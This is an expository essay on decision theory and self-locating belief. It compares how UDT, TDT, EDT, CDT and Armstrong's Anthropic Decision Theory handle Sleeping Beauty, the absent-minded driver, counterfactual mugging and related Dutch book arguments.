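0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.10

so she refuses. In the dollar version, the figure is 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2. Both are exactly a tenth of the values beforehand, −1 paperclip and −$20. The division cancels the factor *n* that the update introduced. It also corrects the calculator case, where the shares are $1 if the statement is true and −$1,000 if it is false, which makes the bet worth −$9.01 again.

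A small change to the marble game gives the suggestion some support. Suppose the experimenter picks one person at random from those with green marbles and follows only her answer. This doesn't change the outcome if they would all have answered alike. But someone who learns that her answer is the one that counts gains further evidence, because her chance of being picked was 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. Her credence in heads falls from 90% back to 50%.

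Yudkowsky at first disliked the suggestion of dividing payoffs by the number of deciders, and it fits awkwardly with TDT, because the whole paperclip depends on what the agent's computation outputs. Division is harmless in a Newcomb's problem with one simulation, since halving both payoffs still leaves one-boxing ahead by $500,000 to $500. But the agent must know how many deciders each possible world contains, so it must decide whether a coarse model of itself, or a proof about itself, counts as one.

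### Accepting the conflict

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* recommends tolerating the inconsistency. An agent who hears about the bet before the experiment should commit herself to refusing it, if she can. An agent who wakes in a green room without having made a commitment should update and accept the bet. According to the post, this is not incoherent, because the two agents have different information and different options. Theorems about betting show that such an agent can accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, but the post argues that she never had the chance to choose the whole series at once.

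The post's better argument is that if an agent should update when she follows CDT but not when she follows EDT, or when she is selfish but not when she is altruistic, then her beliefs about the world depend on her view of how to act. The post calls this "bizarrely ad hoc". Christiano would answer that updating describes something that happens inside a correct calculation of expected utility, rather than a separate step that prepares beliefs for use in a decision.

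One commenter objects that agents who foresee such bets will make themselves stop updating, so eventually almost no agents will update. It would be strange if almost nobody used the correct way to reason. The post's author replies that those agents won't update because their predecessors bound them, and that nobody has bound him. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help an agent who wants her choices to match a plan she never had the chance to commit to.

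### Updateless Decision Theory

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) proposes a theory in which the agent never makes the update. She represents each possible world as a program, and some of these programs run her decision procedure as a subroutine. When she receives an input, she works out what would happen in every program if her procedure returned a given output for that input. She weights the programs by her prior and picks the output with the highest expected utility.

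In the rooms example, the heads program runs her procedure on the input "green" 18 times, and the tails program runs it twice. Returning "yes" gains $12 under heads and loses $52 under tails. Each program has a weight of 1/2, so "yes" has an expected value of −$20 and she returns "no". She never asks which of the runs she is, so she doesn't need an anthropic rule. Armstrong (2011) also starts from decisions, and uses the agent's values where others use anthropic probabilities.

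An agent that refuses to update can still use its observations, because it can return different outputs for different inputs. In another of Dai's examples, the agent draws balls one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw it states a probability that the ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after drawing one red ball the agent says 4/9. This matches an ordinary Bayesian's answer because what the agent says after one red ball affects its score only in the cases where the first ball was red.

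They disagree when her answer also matters in cases that the observation rules out. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) provides the standard example. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money. Judged by the prior, the policy of paying is worth

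0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so UDT tells her to pay. FDT does too, since it uses the observation only to select which output to set. Under CDT and EDT, if she has updated on tails, she compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. A TDT agent who has updated on tails does the same, because the coin, unlike the driver's decision in Parfit's case, doesn't depend on her output.

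### Objections to ignoring what one knows

In counterfactual mugging, the agent hands over $100 knowing that she will get nothing for it. Nesov stipulates that Omega won't return and that she can't count on a version of herself in another branch of the universe collecting the $10,000. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* says of such cases that the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. In the discussion of Nesov's post, a defender of paying argues that, before knowing the result, you should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means paying when the time comes. An opponent replies that the time for wanting this has passed. Pointing out that paying gains $4,950 on average, as calculated before the toss, doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether an agent who knows the result should still care about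 that average.

Raising the stakes makes the policy harder to accept. One participant replaces the $100 with a demand to murder fifteen people, and the $10,000 with the secret of safe artificial intelligence. If the prize is large enough, the prior calculation still favours complying. One reply, based on Yudkowsky's idea of an ethical injunction, is that an agent who seems to face this choice is more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. Another participant calls this a dodge because it changes the problem instead of answering it.

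UDT also depends heavily on the prior. A reader of Nesov's post imagines "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 as a policy, and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so she should pay only if *p* is below about 33%. She can't ignore No-mega once Omega is standing in front of her, because that would be an update. Defenders can reply that a being who rewards payers is about as likely as one who rewards refusers, so the two cancel out. Even so, what she should do now depends on the probability she once gave to meeting beings who never appeared.

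It is also unclear which prior she should use. If it already includes the result of the toss, UDT tells her to keep the $100. The agent in Nesov's story did not know about the deal until after the coin landed, so the prior must be one she could have had, or one she had about coins in general. The commenter in the debate over *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* notes that someone who resolves to act on today's prior might equally well act on the one she had at fifteen, since she would have made the same resolution then if she had known about the theory. The digit of pi in the rooms raises a similar problem, because an agent with enough time could calculate it. Dai leaves open how to handle uncertainty about mathematics.

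Yudkowsky had a different worry about giving up anthropic evidence. Some theories of the universe predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form briefly by chance and have false memories. If some brain would have the agent's experiences whether or not such a theory is true, and she cannot update on being the one who has them, she seems unable to dismiss the idea that she is a Boltzmann brain. One reply is that an updateless agent does not need to decide which kind of brain she is. Her procedure runs in both kinds, and she chooses for the ordinary ones because a Boltzmann brain's choices have almost no consequences.

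An agent can avoid all these objections if she follows TDT, continues to update and doesn't divide responsibility. But in the green room, SIA and the widest form of SSA then lead her to accept the bet, while the narrowest form of SSA leads her to refuse it, which is what she would have wanted beforehand. If she also wants her choices to match her prior plan, she isn't free to use any anthropic rule she likes.

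## Which rules for self-locating belief fit which decision rules?

In the twenty rooms example, an agent who chose for all her copies could avoid counting them twice by using the narrowest form of SSA. Philosophers had met the same problem when they asked which bets Sleeping Beauty would accept on waking. They found that whether 1/2 or 1/3 is a safe answer depends on how she makes decisions.

### Bets that Beauty is sure to lose

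A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone will accept one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. The philosopher Rachael Briggs published one for Sleeping Beauty in 2010, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* works through it. On Sunday, a bookie offers Beauty a bet that pays her $15.20 on heads and costs her $14.90 on tails. Each time she wakes, he offers a second bet, which costs her $19.90 on heads and pays her $5.10 on tails. (Any small margin would do. These figures use ten cents.)

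The Sunday bet is worth 15 cents on average, so she takes it. Suppose she follows EDT and on waking gives heads a probability of 1/3. She expects to make the same choice at both wakings if the coin landed tails, so she values the second bet at

1/3 × −$19.90 + 2/3 × 2 × $5.10 = +$0.17

and accepts. If the coin landed heads, she wins $15.20 and loses $19.90. If it landed tails, she loses $14.90 and wins $5.10 twice. Either way she is $4.70 poorer.

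A causal theorist who answers 1/3 counts only the bet in front of her, values it at −$3.23 and refuses. An evidential theorist who answers 1/2 values the bet at −$4.85 and also refuses. A causal theorist who answers 1/2 refuses too, but she accepts every bet in an older Dutch book by Christopher Hitchcock, which Conitzer (2015) describes in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. With ten cents added to each win, Hitchcock's Sunday bet costs $15 on heads and pays $15.10 on tails, and the waking bet pays $10.10 on heads and costs $10 on tails. Anyone who takes every bet loses $4.90 either way the coin lands.

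| Beauty's decision rule and credence in heads | Value of Briggs's waking bet | Value of Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, 1/3 | −$3.23 | −$3.30 |
| EDT, 1/2 | −$4.85 | −$4.95 |
| EDT, 1/3 | +$0.17 | −$9.97 |
| CDT, 1/2 | −$7.40 | +$0.05 |

Briggs also proved that the pairings in the first two rows are safe from every Dutch book of this kind if Beauty has the same information at every waking. Let P be the ordinary probability of a possible world, N the number of wakings in it, and X what one bet pays there. An evidential theorist who answers 1/2 weights the world by P and expects to collect NX. A causal theorist who answers 1/3 weights it by PN and expects to collect X. Both sum P × N × X over the possible worlds, which is also the value of the bets as judged on Sunday. An evidential theorist who answers 1/3 counts N twice, and a causal theorist who answers 1/2 leaves it out.

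A Dutch book shows something about Beauty only if the bookie knows no more than she does. Hitchcock gives an example that fails this test. On Sunday, Beauty can pay $15 for a ticket worth $30 on heads, and on Monday she can pay $20 for a ticket worth $30 on tails. A causal theorist who answers 1/3 considers both prices fair, and if she buys both tickets she loses $5 however the coin lands. But to sell the second ticket only on Monday, the bookie has to know that it is Monday. If he sold one at every waking, she would make $5 on tails. Conitzer requires that the bookie could still offer the same bets if he slept and forgot along with Beauty. The two Dutch books in the table meet this requirement.

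### The absent-minded driver

Unlike Beauty's choices, the agent's choices in a problem by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein affect how often she has to choose. A driver must take the second exit to get home. The two exits look alike, and at the second she won't remember having passed the first. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to her, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

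If she plans always to leave, she gets 0, and if she plans always to continue, she gets 1. She can do better by randomising. If she continues with probability *p* at each exit, her plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

which is largest when *p* is 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3.

The difficulty begins when she reaches an exit and reconsiders, because she must then decide how likely she is to be at the first. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define two rules that extend the answers to Sleeping Beauty to problems like this one:

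- **Generalized thirding** makes the probability of being at a particular point equal to the chance that her plan takes her there, divided by the number of times she can expect to be in a situation that looks like this.
- **Generalized double halving** assigns probabilities to whole journeys. She rules out the journeys on which she is never in such a situation, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, however many times each of them puts her there.

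Thirding weights each journey by its number of visits, as SIA weights a world by its number of observers. Double halving, like the narrowest form of SSA, ignores the number of visits as long as there is at least one. It is called "double" because in Sleeping Beauty it gives heads a probability of 1/2 both when Beauty wakes and after she learns that it is Monday.

Suppose the driver follows CDT and generalized thirding, and has been continuing with probability 2/3. She is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so her credence that she is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If she is there and continues, she can expect 2, since she then has a 1/3 chance of getting 4 and a 2/3 chance of getting 1. Her options are worth

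continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

They are equal, so she has no reason to depart from her plan.

Under EDT, she assumes that if she adopts a new probability *q* at this exit, she adopts it at both. Under double halving, finding herself at an exit rules out no possible journey, because every journey includes at least one exit. So she values *q* at 4*q* − 3*q*², as she did before setting out, and again settles on 2/3.

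Now suppose that she uses thirding but also takes herself to control both exits. If her plan so far has been *p*, she values *q* at

1/(1 + *p*) × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + *p*/(1 + *p*) × (4 − 3*q*)

The only plan she doesn't want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth 32/27, or about 1.19. The formula counts her choice at the first exit once but her choice at the second exit twice, once in case she is at the first exit and looking ahead, and once in case she is already at the second. She therefore gives too much weight to the advantage of leaving at the second exit, and leaves too often.

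This calculation holds her credences fixed while she considers different values of *q*. If she recalculates them for each *q*, as she should under EDT, she settles on a *q* of about 0.53, which gives a better expected payoff but still less than 4/3. The remaining combination, CDT with double halving, also falls short of 4/3.

| Rule for beliefs | What she takes herself to control | Probability of continuing | Worth |
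|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | This exit only (CDT) | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Double halving | Both exits (EDT) | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Thirding | Both exits, with fixed credences | 4/9 | about 1.19 |
| Thirding | Both exits, with recalculated credences (EDT) | about 0.53 | about 1.28 |
| Double halving | This exit only (CDT) | about 0.74 | about 1.32 |

### A plan that survives may not be the best

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in a 2022 working paper that the two successful pairings work in general. Tewolde and colleagues prove the results again for any problem in which a single agent may forget what she knew or did. They call a plan an equilibrium if an agent following it never sees a gain in departing from it. The plan that is best as judged at the start is always an equilibrium for an agent who combines EDT with double halving. Every equilibrium for that agent is also one for an agent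 who combines CDT with thirding. An agent with either pairing can therefore adopt the best plan and never regret it partway through. The two pairings have exactly the same equilibria if the agent never faces the same situation twice in a single run through the problem.

The reverse doesn't hold. Wei Dai gives a version of the driver's problem in which leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. She should drive past both. But if she follows CDT with thirding and her plan is always to leave, she is certain that she is at the first exit. If she continued there, she would leave at the second exit and get 0, so she sticks to her plan and gets 1. If she follows EDT with double halving, she compares always leaving with always continuing, so she drives past both exits and gets 2.

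Tewolde and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. A plan satisfies CDT with thirding whenever no small change in its probabilities brings a gain proportional to the size of the change. A poor plan can meet this condition, just as ground can be level away from the top of a hill. EDT with double halving is more demanding, since the agent must be unable to gain by any change, large or small, in how she acts in any single kind of situation.

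Even so, she can get stuck if she faces two kinds of situation and has to change her behaviour in both. In one of their games, the agent's plan is worth

5*lrx* + *ry*

where *l* and *r* are her probabilities of going left and right in the first kind of situation, in which she can also go straight on, and *x* and *y* are her probabilities of choosing X and Y in the second. Always going right and choosing Y is worth 1. If she expects to choose Y, she should always go right, and if she always goes right, she should choose Y. She would get 5/4 by going left half the time, going right half the time and choosing X, but she has to make both changes together.

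An agent who could easily find the best plan at the start wouldn't need to worry about inferior equilibria. But according to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, deciding even approximately whether any plan reaches a given value is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding an approximate equilibrium for CDT with thirding is probably easier, and the 2023 paper raises the possibility that this counts in favour of that pairing. This seems a weak reason if the equilibrium found may be as poor as the one in Dai's example.

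### Rooms that are alike but not identical

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information whenever she wakes. Conitzer drops this assumption and constructs a Dutch book that works against EDT whichever answer Beauty gives.

Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember waking on Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday she can pay $20 for a ticket worth $42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket worth $33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

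| | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket | +$22 | −$20 |
| Tickets in white and black rooms | −$24 | +$9 twice |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three equally likely sequences of rooms include a white one: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. So the probability of "opposite" is 2/3. People who disagree about Sleeping Beauty can agree here, because she always wakes twice and no sequence has more than one white room. A causal theorist values the ticket at 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2 and refuses. An evidential theorist reasons that the colour of the room makes no difference to the merits of the bet, so if she buys in the white room she also buys in the black one. She values buying at

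2/3 × 2 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = +$4

Before the experiment, the same policy was worth −$3. She goes wrong because the white walls have ruled out the sequence "black then grey", the only case where buying in a black room loses money, so her calculation includes the gains from buying in black rooms but none of the losses.

Beauty could escape by treating her choice in a white room as no evidence about what she does in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim treat somebody on her left kindly, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. We could also stipulate that a brain examination has shown that wall colour has no influence on Beauty's decisions. The connection between her choices in the two rooms doesn't have to be perfect. If buying in the white room raises the probability that she buys in the black one by *d*, buying has an advantage of $6*d* − $2, so she buys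 whenever *d* is above 1/3.

The example also works without forgetting. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins who share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. They lose the same $2. This case resembles the marble game, in which each of the twenty people knew who she was and the narrowest form of SSA gave no protection either.

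Conitzer thinks the result seriously weakens the case for EDT. In his view, EDT counts an act once for every situation *like* the present one, while the answer 1/2 doesn't depend on how many situations are *indistinguishable* from it. A causal theorist who answers 1/3 would call both of these mistakes, and they cancel only if the situations like the present one are exactly those the agent can't distinguish from it.

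### Where does Timeless Decision Theory belong?

None of these papers proves anything about TDT, so we have to infer from its decision rule which rule for self-locating belief fits it. The driver carries out the same computation with the same inputs at both exits. Under TDT she chooses as if setting its output, which determines what she does at both. TDT resembles EDT in this respect. The two theories differ over correlations that don't run through the agent's computation, as in the chewing-gum case, but the driver's problem has none. TDT should therefore go with double halving, or the narrowest form of SSA. A TDT agent who used SIA would count her visits twice. Since she recalculates whatever depends on her output, she would probably settle on 0.53 rather than 4/9.

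Conitzer's coloured rooms example shows that this fit is limited. A defender of TDT might say that Beauty refuses the ticket because "white" and "black" are different inputs, so she carries out a different computation in each room and controls only one of them. But the same argument would weaken the case for one-boxing whenever Andy's copy chose in a room of a different colour. If Andy may leave wall colour out of the function he shares with his copy, so may Beauty, and a TDT agent who has updated on seeing white then buys the ticket.

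To correct this, she has to change how she uses the observation. Changing her anthropic rule wouldn't help, because SIA and both forms of SSA give "opposite" the same probability of 2/3. A UDT agent judges the policy of buying in coloured rooms by her prior, finds it is worth −$3, and refuses. An FDT agent also refuses if her graph connects the outputs for the two colours, because FDT's formula doesn't discard the sequence that the white walls rule out.

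So in problems like the driver's, a TDT agent who updates can match her prior plan by using the narrowest form of SSA. But no rule for self-locating belief is enough to match it in every problem.

### Do the winnings show which belief is right?

Many writers on Sleeping Beauty hoped to learn the correct credence from the consequences of acting on it. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, which concerns self-locating ("de se") beliefs, Conitzer (2015) proves a result that seems to favour 1/3. He calls a problem additive if Beauty's act at one waking doesn't affect how often she wakes or what she will know later, and if its effect on her total winnings doesn't depend on her other acts. In every additive problem, a causal theorist who uses thirding maximises her expected total winnings. This is because each waking's contribution to that total is weighted by the probability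 of the coin toss outcome that leads to it, and thirding gives indistinguishable wakings credences in the same proportions.

A causal theorist whose credence in heads is 1/2 when she wakes can do worse. Suppose Beauty presses Left or Right each time she wakes. Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 if it landed tails. She values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she presses Left. But over the whole experiment, always pressing Left has an expected value of $1.50, while always pressing Right has an expected value of $2, because she wakes twice on tails and collects $2 each time.

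If the payment for Left rises to $5, an evidential theorist who answers 1/3 makes the opposite mistake. Left is now the better policy, since it pays $2.50 on average and Right pays $2. But she values Left at 1/3 × $5 = $1.67 and Right at 2/3 × 2 × $2 = $2.67, so she presses Right.

Outside additive problems, an agent's winnings can be a poor guide to whether her beliefs are right, as another of Conitzer's examples shows. Beauty wakes exactly three times, with no coin toss. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it all three times. A causal theorist who assumes that her other two choices are alike gains $100 by pressing Right now, whether those choices are both Left or both Right. She reasons this way each time and ends up with $100 instead of $200. Her credences can't be the cause, since nobody would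 dispute that each of the three days has a probability of 1/3. An agent who follows EDT or TDT presses Left, because she compares the $200 for pressing Left every time with the $100 for pressing Right every time.

Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, the payments are as before. On tails, Beauty gets $100 for each press of Left. With the correct credence of 99% in heads, a causal theorist still presses Right and earns an average of $99. If she believed that tails had a probability of 99%, she would press Left and earn an average of $201. The false belief pays better because it happens to offset a failure of coordination between her three selves. Conitzer compares this to winning at roulette because you wrongly thought that red comes up two times in three.

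Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to something else, namely the practice of valuing bets by their average payoff in money. Take a coin that increases your stake by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails. The average return is a gain of 5%, but if you keep staking everything, one head and one tail leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 90% of what you had. Abramowitz therefore has Beauty repeat the experiment many times, carry her wealth forward and try to make it grow as fast as possible. At each waking she stakes a fraction *b* of it on tails at even odds. One experiment that lands heads and one that lands tails together multiply her wealth by

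(1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)²

which is largest when *b* is 1/3. If she calculates on waking, with a credence of 1/3 in heads, she arrives at the same fraction. Abramowitz proves that no Dutch book works against her if she gives this answer and accepts only bets that make her wealth grow. If she answers 1/2, a bookie can offer her bets that leave her about a ninth poorer on tails and very slightly poorer on heads.

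This doesn't show that 1/2 is the wrong answer. The Beauty who loses judges each waking bet on its own, as a causal theorist would. If she followed EDT, she would count the waking bet twice on tails and reject it. An evidential theorist who answered 1/3 would stake 3/5 of her wealth each time. Her wealth would then grow by 2.4% over one heads and one tails experiment, compared with 18.5% for someone who stakes 1/3. Maximising growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so Abramowitz has changed Beauty's utility function, and the same pairings of beliefs and decision rules still succeed.

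### DiGiovanni's reply

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* denies that any of these results could refute an anthropic rule. DiGiovanni calls the opposing view pragmatism. Pragmatists think you should endorse an updating rule only if you act on the credences it gives you and those acts meet the standards of decision theory, such as avoiding Dutch books. They also think nothing else could justify preferring one rule to another.

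DiGiovanni replies that beliefs are basic. An agent first works out how confident to be in different hypotheses, using principles such as giving equal credence to possibilities she can't tell apart, and then acts on the result. If her whole life consisted of one decision, nobody could trap her with a series of bets, but she would still have reason to believe some things rather than others. Pragmatists appeal to simplicity when they choose a prior, and DiGiovanni sees no good reason to allow such considerations for priors but forbid them for updates. He adds that the Dutch book argument needs a basic principle of its own, that later choices should agree with an earlier plan, so pragmatists can't claim to do without such principles.

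His complaint that a pragmatist's beliefs depend on her view of how to act applies here too. Someone undecided between CDT and EDT would have to be undecided between credences of 1/3 and 1/2, for reasons unrelated to the coin.

Finally, he argues that the narrowest form of SSA also fails the pragmatist's test. Conitzer's coloured rooms are one example, and DiGiovanni constructs another. Ten indistinguishable people stand in separate cubicles. If a coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket is offered a bet that, for example, wins her $5 on heads and costs her $1 on tails. Suppose one of them cares only about her own winnings.

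| | Her credence in heads | Value of the bet to her |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone has a jacket | 1/2 | −$0.25 |
| In a red jacket, narrowest SSA | 1/2 | +$2.00 |
| In a red jacket, SIA or widest SSA | 1/11 | −$0.45 |

Here the narrowest form of SSA leads her to accept a bet that she would have wanted to refuse, while SIA leads her to refuse it. The others' choices don't affect her winnings, so the figures are the same under CDT, EDT and TDT. TDT therefore fits the narrowest form of SSA only if the agent values the results of all her instances equally. The driver does, because all her choices contribute to a single payoff. For a selfish TDT agent in a red jacket, SIA is the rule that matches the prior plan.

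This is a strong case against using bets to judge which credences are correct. Conitzer's biased-coin example supports it independently, because the more profitable belief in that example is plainly false. If the best-paying credence can be false, and can change with the agent's values while her evidence stays the same, then a bad betting record doesn't show that a credence is wrong.

The reply establishes less about which credence is right. DiGiovanni's argument for updating starts from how likely one was to exist, and people can disagree about that. He admits some sympathy for the narrowest rule. One commenter agrees that it would be bizarre for beliefs to depend on a decision theory, but takes this as a sign that one of DiGiovanni's own premises is false. This objection is fair, since one could equally respond by rejecting EDT, as Conitzer is inclined to do.

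The reply also doesn't imply that Beauty should take the losing bet. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's surprise that people adjust their beliefs in order to bet in a certain way instead of just betting that way. Beauty can likewise believe that heads has a probability of 1/3 and still refuse Briggs's second bet, either because she follows the policy that was best on Sunday or because she credits each waking with only its share of the winnings. To show that she should take the bet, DiGiovanni needs his separate claim that an agent who has made no commitment should ignore how things looked beforehand, and someone can agree with him about belief but reject that claim.

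A pragmatist might ask what difference a credence of 1/3 makes if Beauty never bets on it. It would matter in a case Conitzer suggests, where Beauty receives chocolate immediately after each choice and cares only about the next few minutes, so her other wakings are irrelevant to her. Suppose that Left gets her three chocolates if the coin landed heads and Right gets her two if it landed tails. If her credence in heads is 1/2, she expects 1.5 chocolates from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. If it is 1/3, she expects 1 from Left and 4/3 from Right, so she presses Right. CDT, EDT and TDT all recommend the same choice for a given credence. But we can't tell which credence is correct by comparing how many chocolates she gets. Right does better on average if we count every waking equally, while Left does better if we first average within each experiment, and the choice between these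 two ways of counting is the original disagreement about Sleeping Beauty.

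## Does the theory need a particular utility function, or an account of who counts as oneself?

The rule for self-locating belief that suits a TDT agent depends partly on whether she cares about all her instances or only about herself. This raises the possibility that TDT works properly only for agents with certain values. Utilitarians seem the most obvious candidates, since they already count a copy's wellbeing as much as their own.

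TDT's formula doesn't require a particular utility function. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by a probability, and an egoist, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer can each supply their own utilities. The advice to take one box in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent wanting money. Under TDT, an ascetic who wants to leave with as little as possible should take both boxes against a 99% accurate predictor, because the opaque box will then probably be empty.

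| What the agent wants | TDT's advice | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible | One box | Both boxes |
| As little money as possible | Both boxes | One box |

Under TDT, one-boxing brings an expected $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so an ascetic who prefers less money takes both boxes. Under CDT, leaving the $1,000 behind makes her $1,000 poorer, so she takes only one. The theories still disagree, as they do for someone who wants more money, because CDT holds the contents of the boxes fixed when comparing her options and TDT does not.

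Utilitarianism adds the claim that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, which the formula never uses. A TDT agent has to compare one person's wellbeing with another's only if her own utility function requires it.

### What expected utility requires

TDT requires the agent's preferences to meet constraints such as transitivity and independence, because otherwise no utility function can represent them. Independence means that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a lottery that gives A on heads and C on tails to one that gives B on heads and C on tails.

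A TDT agent could rank her outputs by a rule other than expected utility, because logical dependence matters only when she works out how probable each outcome would be. The next table applies three rules to Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. One of them, the cautious rule, starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability.

| Rule for ranking outputs | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
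|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Cautious rule | $980,100 | $1,100 |
| Worst outcome only | $0 | $1,000 |

An agent who looks only at the worst outcome takes both boxes, because one-boxing carries a 1% chance of getting nothing. So an agent can choose the output of a computation without maximising expected utility, but an agent who follows a sufficiently pessimistic rule won't one-box, which is the answer TDT's defenders care about most.

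Rules that violate independence also have a drawback unrelated to predictors. Suppose an agent gets $100 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she chooses between $70 for certain and an 80% chance of $100. Under the cautious rule, she values her options as follows.

| | Take the $70 | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 70 + 0.5² × 30 = $77.50 | 0.9² × 100 = $81 |
| After tails | $70 | 0.8² × 100 = $64 |

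She plans to gamble, but then takes the $70. This resembles what happened in the green room, except that nobody has copied her. Armstrong points out that when an agent's preferences change predictably, outsiders may be able to exploit her by selling her something she will later pay to reverse.

An updateless agent with the cautious rule would keep to her plan and gamble, so the rule is easier to combine with UDT than with a version of TDT that updates. But work on updateless theories usually assumes expected utility. In *Understanding Trust*, for instance, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents preserve their own properties over time. They sketch results for several versions of UDT, all for agents who maximise expected utility.

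The theory also requires the agent to have preferences over whole outcomes. Setting a computation's output can change things in several places at once, so the agent has to compare complete descriptions of what happens, including what happens to her other instances. Her preferences can still depend on which options are available. For example, someone who never takes the largest slice of cake, but would take the same slice if a larger one were on the plate, can count "took the largest slice" as part of the outcome. Indexical preferences, which are about "me", are harder to express this way.

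Whether utility should have an upper limit is a separate question. Without a limit, expected utility can be infinite, which is as much a problem for CDT and EDT as for TDT. Copies make such cases easy to construct. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that the agent has 2 copies, a 1/4 chance that she has 4, a 1/8 chance that she has 8, and so on. SIA multiplies each probability by the number of copies, so every possibility gets a weight of 1, and infinitely many equal weights can't be rescaled to sum to 1. If the agent avoids SIA but adds up her copies' gains, she can't use expected value to rank a policy that gives each copy $1 against one that gives each copy $2, because both have infinite expected value.

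Armstrong says that an agent who doesn't use anthropic probabilities can cope with infinitely many observers if her utilities are bounded or if she has a finite number of options. Bounded utilities solve the problem in this example, but a finite number of options doesn't seem to be enough, since the agent had only two.

### Anthropic Decision Theory

Armstrong's Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT) replaces anthropic rules with facts about what the agent values. He describes it as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. An ADT agent gives each world the probability an outside observer would, such as 1/2 for each side of a fair coin, and never assigns a probability to being one copy or another.

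She does need to know how other agents' decisions are related to hers. Armstrong calls any restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach a *linking*. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical players who believe that they will decide alike both cooperate, which makes their belief true. Believing that they would decide differently would not be self-confirming, because both would then defect. Under ADT, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility given that linking.

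Armstrong's main example is a coupon. Every time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can pay £*x* for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since she can't tell her wakings apart, she buys at all of them or at none. On heads she loses £*x* once, and on tails she gains £(1 − *x*) twice. If she adds up the gains of her different wakings, as a total utilitarian would, buying is worth

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

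so she should pay up to £2/3. If she averages over her wakings instead, buying is worth

1/2 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − *x*

and she should pay up to £1/2.

SIA and SSA also lead to these prices for someone who considers only the coupon in front of her, because they give tails probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2, respectively. As in Briggs's proof, the price is the same whether Beauty doubles the value of winning, because there are two winners, or doubles the weight of tails, because there are two wakings.

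The match extends to SSA's reference class. If Beauty averages over 98 other people as well as her own wakings, buying raises the average by 2(1 − *x*)/100 on tails and lowers it by *x*/99 on heads, so she should pay up to about 66.4p. This matches the widest form of SSA, which, with 98 other observer-moments in each world, gave heads a probability of about 0.336 and so tails about 0.664. The more people Beauty averages over, the closer her price comes to £2/3, just as a wider reference class brings SSA closer to SIA.

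Two ADT agents can therefore disagree about the coupon exactly as supporters of SIA and SSA do, even though both agents give tails a probability of 1/2. They disagree about whether it is better for two of Beauty's wakings to gain £1 each than for only one to gain £1.

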